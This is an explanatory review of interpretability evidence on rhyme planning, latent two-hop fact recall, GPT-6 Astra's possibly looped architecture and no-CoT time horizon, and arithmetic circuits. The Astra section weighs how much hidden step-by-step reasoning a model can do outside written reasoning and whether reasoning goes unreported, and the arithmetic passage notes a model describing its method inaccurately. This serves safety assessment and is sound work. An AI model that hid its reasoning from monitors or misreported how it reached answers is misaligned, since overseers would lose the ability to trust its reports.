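The most direct attempts to repeat Anthropic's steering experiment used much smaller models. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) reported that steering worked at a single position in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, as it had in Claude. A note added in July 2026 narrowed the claim. The effective position in these models is the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme word, whereas in Claude it was the newline, a line earlier.

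In the September study, Jacopin tested four base models with 0.6B to 2.6B parameters. The first prompts stopped just before the rhyme word. In Gemma 2 2B, boosting a feature for "around" at the final token raised that word's probability from about one in 20 million to 48%, while the same intervention at a newline did nothing. Random features also had their largest effects at the final token, though these effects were far weaker. Any intervention there seems to influence the next word most directly, so a large effect at that position is poor evidence of when the model chose its rhyme.

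Those prompts also left the model almost nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore cut the prompts off at the newline and had the models write the whole last line. When he boosted "around" at the newline in Gemma, it became the first word in 703 of 720 lines. In one poem whose third line ended in "about", the most likely completion was "Around the town, she went about." The intervention changed how the line began but not its rhyme. In Claude, by contrast, the injected word usually appeared at the end of the line.

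Jacopin's transcoder might have missed the plan, so he also replaced the model's entire state at the newline, at every layer, with the state from a poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.12). The test could have detected a shift in as few as 1.4% of lines. But it covered only Gemma 2 2B, which rhymed as intended in just 28% of lines without the replacement.

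### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the size of the transcoders. Anthropic's had 30 million features, while Jacopin's largest had 2.5 million. A transcoder with fewer features may merge concepts that a larger one separates, or miss them.

Anthropic's team found features by tracing back from finished lines, while Jacopin searched for features whose outputs favoured a rhyme word. Jacopin's kind of feature is good at making a model write the word immediately, but a feature that holds a word for later use might not favour that word in its outputs. The choice of feature can also greatly change the size of the effect. In one of Jacopin's Qwen3 set-ups, replacing a single injected feature increased it from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold.

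One null result has already failed to generalise. In the earlier paper, Jacopin tried six methods that work on the full activations, found that none could redirect rhymes in Gemma 2 2B, and concluded that they could not detect planning. But Maar and colleagues redirected rhymes in all 23 of their models using similar steering vectors. In his July note, Jacopin therefore limits the conclusion to the six methods as he had tested them.

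Patching the newline avoids the problems with transcoders, and the results for small models agree. Ma and Rui found no appreciable effect in any of their models below 27B, and Jacopin found none in Gemma 2 2B. Models of 1B or 2B therefore probably do not depend on the newline for their rhymes.

Size alone cannot explain which of the larger models use the newline, so something about Gemma's design or training must matter as well. Gemma-3-27B uses it, but Llama-3.1-70B apparently does not, though it is more than twice as large. Gemma2 9B responds to steering at the newline, while patching there has no effect in the newer and larger Gemma-3-12B.

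Tokenization is unlikely to be the main reason Gemma differs from Qwen and Llama. Qwen and Llama combine a comma and the following newline into one token, while Gemma keeps them separate. But *What's the plan?* found the same divide between the families, even though its example lines mostly end without a comma.

### Emergence or artefact

Planning at the newline may emerge with scale. Within each family, probes at the newline find more information about the rhyme in larger models. Steering towards a single word works better in Gemma3 27B than in Gemma2 9B, and larger Qwen3 models are better at switching rhymes. If so, Claude 3.5 Haiku may plan at the newline because it is larger than these models. Jacopin describes it as 100 to 1,000 times larger than the models he tested, though he cites no source.

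Training could produce the same pattern. Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning after instruction tuning, which Claude has had and Jacopin's models have not. Hanna and Ameisen suggest this may be because a model in ordinary pre-training always continues from the correct text, so it never has to complete a line that it prepared badly. Training on its own outputs may encourage more planning.

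The other reading is that the Claude result depends a good deal on its method, including the unreported steering strength, and on the examples selected. Llama-3.1-70B fits the emergence reading poorly because it is a large model that rhymes without relying on the newline.

The emergence reading seems the stronger of the two, at least as an account of what is possible. The patching result in Gemma-3-27B did not rely on a transcoder or a choice of features, so neither can explain it. The artefact that Jacopin found also does not look like the Claude result, because it put the injected word at the start of the line and left the ending unchanged. But selection could still make planning in Claude look more common than it is.

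### How far to update on Claude

The table gives rough likelihood ratios, based on judgement, for the general claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. They should all be closer to 1 for a reader who thinks models from different companies have little in common.

| Finding in open models | Part of the claim about Claude | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B use the newline | It stores the rhyme at the newline | 2 |
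| Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B rely on the last word | It stores the rhyme at the newline | 0.7 |
| Models up to 2.6B do not use the newline | It stores the rhyme at the newline | 0.95 |
| Steering towards one word partly works in Gemma3 27B | It has a specific word in mind | 1.2 |
| Lines favour their own rhyme in all 23 models | It writes towards the word | 1.3 |
| Steered Qwen3 lines suit the new rhyme no better | It writes towards the word | 0.85 |

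Two teams found that Gemma3 27B uses the newline, but this counts as one finding because they studied the same model. The table leaves out steering at the last word because it should work whether the model plans or improvises.

If a reader starts at 60% for each part of the claim, these ratios raise the probability that the model stores information at the newline to about 67%, that this information is a specific word to 64%, and that the model writes towards that word to 62%. For the rabbit couplet, Anthropic's direct measurements are much stronger evidence than results from any stand-in. The open-model results mainly make it less likely that those measurements were artifacts of the transcoder.

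Repeating Anthropic's full procedure on an instruction-tuned open model with at least 70B parameters would change these numbers most. Researchers would train a wide transcoder, choose the poems at random in advance, and trace planned-word features back from finished lines. They would steer at every position while the model wrote whole lines, and patch activations at the newline as a check that doesn't depend on the transcoder. They would need to score specific words as well as rhyme sounds.

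If such a test had a 60% chance of succeeding when Claude generally plans this way and a 15% chance when it does not, success would raise confidence that Claude plans this way from 60% to 86%, and failure would lower it to 41%. The main obstacle is that training the transcoders is, according to Ma and Rui, effectively a second training run.

Gemma-3-27B would be easier to start with, because patching has already shown that its newline affects the rhyme. Researchers could check how often Anthropic's method finds planned-word features there. If it found them in only half of the poems, as it did in Claude, while patching worked in nearly all of them, the method's failure to find them in the rest of Claude's poems would look more like a limitation of the method.

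## Two-step fact recall without written reasoning

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues claim that the model also takes these two steps before it writes anything. In their attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin, which they call a shortcut, operates alongside the two-step one.

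The researchers tested the graph by changing the activity of features inside the model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other states' capitals. When they suppressed the features that prepare the model to name a capital, it named something other than a capital. They also ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, found the features that represented California, and substituted them for the Texas features in the Dallas prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento". Substituting features for places that are not US states sometimes required a stronger intervention.

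The swap shows that the state features can determine the answer. It is weaker evidence of how much the model relies on the Texas step, rather than the shortcut, when it ordinarily answers "Austin", because the intervention activates the two-step route more strongly than a normal prompt does.

The closest an outsider can get to this swap is a prompt such as "Suppose Dallas were in California", but that prompt supplies the middle step. Any model that can recall California's capital could then answer "Sacramento", whether or not it normally uses Texas as an intermediate step to reach "Austin".

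### What the claim predicts

If a model can join two facts internally, it should be able to do so even when no training document combines them. It should usually fail when it lacks either fact, and if it gets the middle step wrong, its final answer should reflect that mistake. For example, there is a Kansas City in Missouri and a smaller one in Kansas. When asked for the capital of the state Kansas City is in, a model should answer Topeka if it places the city in Kansas when asked directly, and Jefferson City if it places it in Missouri. Ordinary text often pairs Kansas City with each of these capitals, so a serious test would need obscure towns that the model misplaces.

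Suppose a model gets the first fact right for 90% of a set of questions and the second fact right for 80%. If these successes are independent, it gets both right for 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the questions, and it would score 72% if it always combined the two facts. The successes may not be independent, because a model is often more accurate about famous subjects than obscure ones, but the share of questions with both facts right must still be between 70% and 80%.

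A score of 30% would suggest that the model often fails to combine facts it knows. A score of 90% would be too high to come from combining known facts alone, so the model must be answering some questions correctly without knowing one of the facts, perhaps by remembering the final answer or guessing well.

Guessing matters for low scores too. Let *c* be the share of questions on which the model joins the facts, among those where it knows both. Let *g* be its chance of being right by some other route on all the remaining questions. Then

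score = 0.72c + (1 − 0.72c)g

With a score of 30%, *c* is 42% if there are no lucky answers, 31% if *g* is 10%, and only 9% if *g* is 25%. The same score could therefore come from a model that joins facts fairly often or from one that hardly ever does. To interpret the score, a tester has to test the single facts separately and find some way to remove the lucky answers.

### Removing remembered pairs and popular guesses

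The Dallas question would be a poor test from outside, because Dallas and Austin appear together in so many documents that a model could have memorised the pair. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tried to build questions that rule out this explanation. They took pairs of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and searched about 4.8 billion documents from open training corpora. If any name for the subject of a question appeared in the same document as any name for its answer, they dropped the question.

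One question that survived was "Who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year Ryan Cayabyab was born?" Cayabyab was born in 1954, and Linus Pauling won the prize that year. Few writers would have a reason to mention the two men together.

Ruling out guesses based on frequency requires a different control. Yang and colleagues removed the subject from each question, asked it again, and excluded the question for any model that still answered correctly. One excluded question asked who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in the year Turid Balke was born, which was 1921, the year of Einstein's prize. With the subject removed, it read "In the year, the Nobel Prize in Physics was awarded to", and a model could still answer correctly because "Einstein" is a good guess for a physics laureate whatever the year.

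They also excluded answers in which the model wrote the middle step before the final answer. They call the resulting measure latent composability. It is the share of two-step questions that a model answers correctly, among those where it knows both single facts. Because the measure is limited to those questions, it doesn't need the independence assumption behind the 72% figure.

They tested 41 models, and these were the scores of the two best:

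| Model | All questions | Country as the middle step | Year as the middle step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 82.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 84.5% | 5.7% |

The overall scores mostly reflect the choice of questions. In about 96% of the 7,232 questions, the intermediate fact is a year, because the document search removed most of the others. The result for countries is striking but narrow, since it comes from only 166 questions, 101 of which ask for the national anthem of the country where a university is located.

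The result does not seem to depend on gaps in the document search. When the team also removed pairs that Google Search found together anywhere on the web, the country scores fell by only about 3% in relative terms, averaged over the five models with enough questions left. Scores were about three times as high on a similar mix of questions without the controls, so earlier tests that lacked such controls probably overstated how much the models joined facts.

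The team could check the order of learning only in OLMo 7B, an open model with public training data and many saved versions from different stages of training. They could also search its training text for subjects and answers that appeared together, since the model might have remembered those pairs. They found 110 two-step questions with no such pair for which OLMo learned both single facts at some point. It answered 13 of them correctly at some stage, 12 of them only after learning both facts. This order is expected if the model joins the two facts, but 13 correct answers is a very small number.

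The published examples give less clear evidence on whether wrong answers match a wrong middle step. One model correctly gave 1946 as the founding year of Nyenrode Business University and Hermann Hesse as that year's winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature. Asked who won the prize in the year the university was founded, it named Albert Camus, who won in 1957. In another example, the model correctly named Jack Nicklaus as the winner of the Masters golf tournament in a man's birth year, then added that the year was 1966. The man was born in 1975, and Nicklaus won in both years. Yang and colleagues had already excluded that question as guessable. A remark added after an answer is also poor evidence of how the model reached it, but the case shows that a correct final answer can accompany a wrong middle step.

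### Invented facts

Searching documents can never completely rule out remembered pairs in a closed model, because outsiders do not have its training data. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by teaching models made-up facts about characters' spouses and the spouses' birthplaces. For instance, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models learned these two facts from separate documents and then had to name the city where Russ's spouse was born.

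There were 693 such chains. For 450 of them, the training data also included the two-step question and its answer, so that the models could practice joining facts. For the other 243, it included only the single facts, each paraphrased 30 times, and the researchers tested the models on the two-step questions.

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. The two GPT models are closed, but OpenAI's fine-tuning service allows outsiders to train them. All four models recalled the single facts well, and they could often answer the two-step questions if they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer directly, their accuracy was no better than chance. The two open models also assigned about the same probability to the correct answers as to answers shuffled among the questions, so they showed no sign of partial learning.

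The layers in which the facts were stored do not seem to explain the failure. A model's layers run in order, so if it finds "Hay" only in a late layer, it cannot then use an earlier layer to look up Hay's birthplace. But if storage were random, the order should be right about half the time, and accuracy should be around 50%, not zero. Balesni and colleagues also forced Llama to store the first set of facts in earlier layers than the second, and it still failed.

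The result changed when only one of the two facts was invented. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. Llama had learned in its original training that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 sets of invented facts, it answered about 20% of such questions correctly without writing the middle step.

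No earlier document could link an invented person to Odersky, so the model could not have memorized the pair. It was probably not guessing popular answers either, because it gave the correct answers a higher probability than shuffled ones, and a model that guessed without regard to the person would do equally well on both. The fine-tuning contained only the first step, so it could not have taught the model to answer the two-step questions directly.

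Llama recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. Multiplying these rates, as before, gives a score of roughly 64% if it had always combined the facts correctly, so it did so in roughly a third of the cases where it could have. This estimate is rough because it multiplies averages taken over quite different subjects. Still, the result is the cleanest published evidence here that a language model can combine separately learned facts without written reasoning. It comes only from Llama because the team did not repeat the half-invented experiment on GPT-4o.

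### Why some facts combine and others do not

Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model may represent the middle entity in the wrong form. When the model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, it learns to output the word "Hay". Looking up Hay's birthplace requires "Hay" as an input, and the internal state that produces the word may not work as that input. They leave open why one real fact makes such a difference.

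In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small, eight-layer transformer from scratch on artificial facts and some two-step questions. They left one group of facts out of all the two-step training questions. The model learned to use a fact from this group as the first step of a new question if the second step was a fact that had appeared in two-step training questions. When the second step came from the withheld group, the model's accuracy stayed near chance.

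In both cases, the model had formed an internal representation of the middle entity by layer 5. For the withheld facts, however, training had taught the later layers only to output an already computed answer. They had never had to work out the answer from an internal representation of the middle entity. Extra training that presented those facts to the later layers in that form substantially improved the results.

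This pattern matches the invented-fact experiments. Recall worked when the first step was invented and the second was a real fact, which had probably appeared in many combinations in Llama's training data. It failed when both steps were invented. If the explanation also applies to large models, recall should fail when the first step is real and the second is invented. It would be useful to test this through a fine-tuning service, although a small transformer trained on symbols is very different from a commercial model.

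Other training experiments had similar results. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found that two-step recall failed even when a model recalled 97% of the single facts. Training on combined facts helped with new questions about the individuals in those facts, but never with questions about individuals who had not appeared in combined facts. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, report that a standard transformer answered almost no questions correctly when the middle entity had not appeared in any two-step training example. Two variants of a new looped design, which feeds the middle entity back in for a second pass, answered these questions almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answers. With ordinary training on every token, accuracy on these questions rose and then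 declined.

The difference between countries and years may have the same cause. People often refer to countries indirectly and then state something about them, as in "the president of the country where she was born", but they seldom do this with years. Yang and colleagues offer a similar explanation as speculation. If this is right, Texas should be an unusually easy middle step, because so much ordinary writing connects facts through it.

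### Newer models and repeated questions

The 2024 scores are out of date. In January 2026 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reported that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions without written reasoning. Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%. Yang and colleagues used different questions, so their scores can't be compared directly with these, but Greenblatt's results are strong evidence that current models can do two-step recall.

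The drop in accuracy from two-step to three-step questions roughly fits chaining. A two-step question requires one join between facts, and a three-step question requires two. If a model knew all the facts and each join succeeded independently 60% of the time, it would answer 36% of three-step questions, close to Gemini's 34%. The same calculation for Claude Opus 4 gives about 10%, against the observed 7%. This is not strong evidence for chaining, because remembered answers would probably also be rarer for longer chains.

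A model's score also depends on how the tester lays out the prompt. Some testers repeat the question or add filler tokens (text with no useful content, such as a row of dots) before the model answers. The extra text gives the model more positions at which to compute, but no more layers. In 2024 the extra positions were hard to exploit. Balesni and colleagues describe earlier work in which models learned to use filler only when trained on a particular mixture of data.

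*Think Fast* (2026) measured the effect of repetition on several tasks done without written reasoning. On a lookup task, in which the model follows a chain of links, one repeat raised GPT-4o's score by 5.5 percentage points from 43.8% (95% interval 0.6 to 10.6). With more repeats, its score was not clearly higher than with the original prompt. The effects were larger on a causal-reasoning task. Claude Opus 4.6 gained about 12 points from ten repeats and about 20 from fifty, from a baseline of 23.7%. Claude Opus 4.1 gained about 11 points from two repeats but scored 8.5 points below its baseline with fifty.

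Testers should report results for the plain question as well as the best prompt. Success after fifty repeats of the question shows that a model can reach the answer without writing intermediate steps, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when the model reads the question once, as Claude did in the Dallas case. Testers of newer models also have to rule out hidden reasoning, which could be confused with a benefit from repetition.

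On the same benchmark, the best models could reliably track data through five or six links. Following links is easier when a model does not have to retrieve each one from memory. Balesni and colleagues found that Llama could sometimes join two invented facts if both were in the prompt. Even this ability can be fragile in smaller models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models about seven sentences containing a link between people and a birth year. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, found the year about half the time, and most of their advantage over the other models disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text. Models of that size are probably poor stand-ins for Gemini 3 Pro on this kind of task.

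### What correct answers leave open

The tests that pair a real fact with an invented one show that models can sometimes combine two facts without writing out their reasoning. This doesn't establish that the middle fact exists inside the model as a distinct feature, which is what Lindsey and colleagues claim for Texas.

To name the anthem of the country where the Royal University of Law and Economics is based, a model might retrieve "Cambodia" and use it to look up the anthem, "Nokor Reach". Alternatively, the university's name might activate a loose collection of associations with Cambodian places and people, and "Nokor Reach" might be the anthem that fits them best. Either route could succeed even if the university and the anthem never appeared together in training. The second route would also explain some of the gap between countries and years, since a country has many more associations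 than 1954 does.

Errors that match a wrong middle step would not reveal the form of that step. If a model wrongly associates a town with Kansas, it may name Topeka by either route. This kind of test can still provide good evidence against memorised pairs.

Open models offer more direct evidence. Yang and colleagues took internal states from Mistral 7B as it processed the description of the middle entity and inserted them into a different prompt to see what the model would name. The states yielded the correct country more often than the correct year, matching the difference in scores. This suggests that the middle entity is often represented fairly explicitly when the model successfully joins the two facts. But the small transformers formed the middle entity and then failed to use it, so its presence alone does not explain a correct answer.

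The reply also doesn't show the order of the steps. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, reports several studies finding that earlier layers identify the middle entity and later ones use it. Some failures seem to occur because the model identifies that entity too late, and rerunning part of the computation can correct them. The survey also describes a small transformer that solves a path-finding task by working backwards from the goal. A model could in principle reach the correct answer, "Austin", by working forwards, by working backwards, or by retrieving facts about Dallas and about state capitals at the same time and then combining them.

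### Do low scores count against the Dallas claim?

GPT-4o's score of 5.7% on questions about years counts very little against the claim about the Dallas prompt. Lindsey and colleagues reported a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku on an easy question with a very familiar middle step, Texas. GPT-4o's low score would be unsurprising whether or not they were right. If the chance of such a low score were 0.50 with the Dallas circuit and 0.55 without it, the likelihood ratio would be about 0.9, which would lower a reader's confidence in the Dallas claim from 60% to 58%.

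The country scores are more relevant because a US state resembles a country in this respect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closely related model, scored 82.6% on those questions. Such a result might be twice as likely if Claude 3.5 Haiku also joins facts through familiar places than if it doesn't, which would raise confidence that it does from 60% to 75%. Confidence in a distinct Texas feature would rise less, because looser associations could produce the same scores. The steering experiment is still by far the best evidence for that feature.

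Low scores are a bigger problem for the same paper's broader claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku "routinely" uses several reasoning steps internally. Balesni and colleagues included this model in their tests of real two-step questions, and many of the models they tested scored zero in most categories when they had to answer directly. The test did not exclude pairs of facts that appeared together in training, which should have made the questions easier. A reader could accept the Dallas result and still doubt that the model joins facts this way in most subjects.

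## GPT-6 Astra and the claim about its computation depth

A model that answers immediately must complete every step of a recall question in one pass through its layers, so the number of layers should limit how many steps it can take. In September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra is a looped transformer, a network that sends each token through some of the same layers more than once. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the depth of the computation graph for the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

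Pachocki's statement neither confirms nor denies the looping. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited how far it uses the technique, which implies that Astra loops to some extent. Pachocki also promised more details later. For now, outsiders can't count the layers or the loops and can only examine Astra's answers.

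### Thirty-two layers used twice

A network of 64 layers has the same serial depth as a looped network of 32 layers that every token passes through twice, because both apply 64 layers in sequence. In the looped network, the output of layer 32 goes back into layer 1, which processes it as step 33. Making the layers wider would not change the serial depth, because the units within a layer work in parallel. Writing a token does allow more steps, since the model reads the token back and starts a new pass.

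The looped network has half as many layer weights but needs about as much computation per token, so timing the replies would not distinguish the two designs. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) guesses that Astra has three or four loops, based on Pachocki's statement rather than any measurement.

The two designs may differ in how well they combine facts. Suppose a question needs a fact stored in layer 20 and then one stored in layer 10. In the 64-layer network, the computation has already passed layer 10 when it finds the first fact, so the network needs another copy of the second fact in a later layer. The looped network reaches layer 10 again at step 42 and can look up the second fact there. If large models store facts this way, looping could improve multi-step recall without increasing serial depth.

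### Chained questions

Soon after the release, an independent tester wrote 24 prompts, most of them chains of facts, and told the models to give the answer as their first token. The tester ran each prompt at least 20 times on both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for a total of 540 samples per model. The API reported zero reasoning tokens for every sample, and Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

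One group of questions asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the namesake of a capital city's airport, and the versions differ in how much the model has to work out to identify the city:

| Starting point of the question | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Samples per model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
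| The last capital downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, with "Einstein's birthplace" for Ulm | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Few airports are named after inventors, so a model could guess the most likely inventor without working out the geography. If Astra always did this, it would score about the same on all four versions. It almost certainly knows where Einstein was born, so the fall from 62% to 20% looks more like a limit on the number of steps it can take than a gap in its knowledge.

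The samples come from only 24 questions, several of them close variants of each other, so the test is smaller than the sample counts make it look. The gap between the models is too wide and consistent to be sampling noise, but the percentages may not hold for chained questions in general.

### The no-CoT time horizon

A broader measure is the no-CoT time horizon, the time a person typically needs for tasks that the model completes without written reasoning in half of its attempts. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff found that this horizon had doubled roughly every year.

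To estimate it, researchers fit a curve to the model's success rates. In simplified form, the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a log t + b))

The horizon is the time t at which p(t) = 0.5, which gives log t = −b/a. The slope *a* is negative because longer tasks are harder. If the model does well on nearly everything, *a* is close to zero, and a small change in the data can move the horizon by hours.

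*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports Astra's results on 37 of the benchmarks from *Think Fast*. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them. Fitting the curve to the 31 short-answer benchmarks gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with no usable upper bound. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This brought the estimate down to about 19 minutes, with a 95% interval of 8 minutes to an hour. Overall, they think the horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes.

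The assumption is reasonable, since Astra already fails many short puzzles, but the estimate depends largely on it. With three imaginary benchmarks at 4, 8 and 16 hours, the median estimate is 43 minutes. If the researchers instead drop the saturated benchmarks, the median is 9 minutes, which is probably too low because those benchmarks contain the tasks Astra does best.

The same method had given GPT-5.5 a horizon of 3.0 minutes, with an interval of 0.84 to 62 minutes that covers Astra's whole range. The raw scores are stronger evidence of a large improvement. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks and scored 19.5 percentage points higher on average across all 37. Some of this gain may come from the different system prompt the researchers gave Astra, which helped it answer without reasoning.

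The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, made a separate estimate using only competition mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the result as 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had earlier estimated 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on mathematics and found that the horizon was doubling every nine months. At that rate, the increase from Sol to Astra would have taken more than two years. AISI warns that its estimate for Astra may be too high because the model may have seen some of the problems in training.

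### Looping and its rivals

OpenAI attributes the jump to better training. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that improved pretraining makes the models much smarter even without verbalised reasoning. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, also credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. The tester who wrote the 24 prompts found greater intelligence an inadequate explanation, because some specific mechanism must let the model retrieve and combine more facts in one pass.

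Looping would be such a mechanism, and it is compatible with OpenAI's account, since a company may adopt a looped design because it makes pretraining work better. In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its written reasoning. It says that this control is correlated with the no-CoT gains, but does not say whether architecture contributed to those gains.

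The jump could also have happened because the questions were familiar from training, or because the model reasoned without the API reporting it. Either explanation would make the jump less interesting. The table shows how a tester could distinguish between each pair of explanations.

| Explanations | Prediction that separates them | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looping or better training | Looping helps mainly with joining facts, better training also with recalling them | Indirect and mixed |
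| Looping or familiar questions | Looping also helps on newly written questions | Large gains on the 24 prompts, none reported for new mathematics problems |
| Looping or unreported reasoning | Looping adds a fixed number of steps, so long puzzles still defeat the model | Astra fails many such puzzles |
| Better training or familiar questions | Gains from training survive new numbers in old problems | No published test |
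| Better training or unreported reasoning | With reasoning, replies take longer as questions need more steps | No published timings |
| Familiar questions or unreported reasoning | Only reasoning helps on new questions | The gains on new questions count against familiarity alone |

Unreported reasoning looks unlikely. One of the 24 prompts was a cipher with a worked example, which is much easier to solve with written working, and Astra failed it on all 20 attempts. In the time-horizon tests, it solved only 31% of the sudoku puzzles and 15% of the KenKen puzzles, which are similar number grids. A model writing out unreported reasoning should have done better. OpenAI reports a similar increase in ability when it prevented the model from reasoning, including on tasks that require an immediate numerical answer. Customers cannot repeat that test because OpenAI has no plans to offer the setting.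 The outside researchers had to use low effort and strict instructions instead, though this produced no reported reasoning tokens.

If many of the chained questions were newly made up, as the tester says, familiarity cannot explain the results on them. It could still have inflated the mathematics figure, because AISI's problems come from competitions and a good score on fact chains is little evidence of whether Astra had seen those problems. Changing the numbers in the competition problems and computing new answers would be a simple check.

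Looping and better training are the hardest pair of explanations to tell apart. In small-scale experiments, reusing layers improved multi-step mathematics but left the amount of stored information almost unchanged, so if Astra's gains came mainly from looping, they should be largest on tasks that require many steps and little knowledge. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* compares Astra with GPT-5.5, and its results partly fit this prediction. Scores rose by 8 and 9 points on two sets of A-level exam questions. They rose from 63% to 100% on a task that involves following a chain of links, including chains of ten, and from 44% to 100% on causal reasoning.

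Other results fit the looping claim less well. Sudoku takes many steps and almost no knowledge, yet the score rose by only six points. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, depends heavily on knowledge, and the score rose by 25. Better training could also produce large gains on multi-step tasks, for example if the network learned to do each step in fewer layers. The comparison is at best weak evidence for looping.

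A fairer test would count only chains whose single facts both models know, as Yang and colleagues did, but the published tests of Astra did not check this. Even a clear win for Astra could come from training rather than looping, so the most useful experiment would vary the number of loops and keep the weights fixed. OpenAI could do that with Astra, and anyone can do it with an open looped model. Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter research model, can run with up to 64 loops. Its scores on a common-sense test level off after about eight loops, while its mathematics and coding scores benefit from more. If its scores on newly written fact chains also improved with more loops, looping would become a more credible explanation for Astra's results.

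### Whether the results contradict the depth statement

The statement could be true even if Astra were four times as deep as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, provided that Sol is among the "present frontier models". Suppose GPT-4 had a depth of 100, an invented figure. "Within a factor of two" then allows any depth from 50 to 200, so Sol could be at 50 and Astra at 200.

*How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* gives a rough rule from experiments on open-weight models, in which 1.3 times as many layers went with a doubling of the no-CoT horizon. If Astra is *r* times as deep as Sol, the rule predicts that its horizon is longer by a factor of

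2^(ln r / ln 1.3)

This factor is about 6 for twice the depth and 39 for four times the depth. AISI's figures differ by a factor of 8.6, which corresponds to a depth ratio of about 2.3. The jump is therefore compatible with Pachocki's statement even if depth caused all of it.

The figure of 2.3 is not a reliable estimate of Astra's depth. The experiments behind the rule had several confounders, and models with more layers usually have more parameters. Repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones, so a network that looped many more times than Pachocki's statement allows might show the same modest gain. The results therefore do not confirm the statement.

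Depth is a loose guide to what a model can do in one pass. Astra's score on competition mathematics problems rose by about 12 points from 77% when researchers appended 500 counting tokens, a filler that adds no depth. Redwood Research calls its measure of serial depth a good but imperfect proxy for how much hidden step-by-step reasoning a model can do. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving says that experts on circuit complexity, the theory of what networks of limited depth can compute, told him a limit on depth is of little use unless it is very low. He regards a limit in the hundreds as no real limit.

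The outside tests should therefore change confidence in the depth statement only slightly. Suppose a reader thinks the statement is 80% likely to be true, and a jump of this size has a probability of 0.15 if it is true and 0.25 if Astra is much deeper. These numbers are invented, but they allow for the possibility that a much deeper model would be more likely to produce a large jump. The likelihood ratio is 0.6, so the reader's confidence falls to 71%. The tests also cover only the model as OpenAI currently runs it. When Pachocki made the statement, Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that it would also be true of a model whose loop count is low now but easy to raise.

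## Addition: what wrong answers reveal about the method

The tests of recall and depth mostly counted correct answers. In arithmetic, wrong answers can be more useful for identifying a model's method. Any sound method of adding 36 and 59 gives 95, but different methods tend to produce different mistakes, which an outsider can see.

Lindsey and colleagues claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" using two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum and the other works out its last digit. But when they asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens, the method taught in school.

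### Two paths to 95

On the rough path, a feature for adding "something near 36 to something near 60" activates a feature for sums near 92. On the exact path, other features detect that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together they activate a "lookup table" feature for that pair of digits, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

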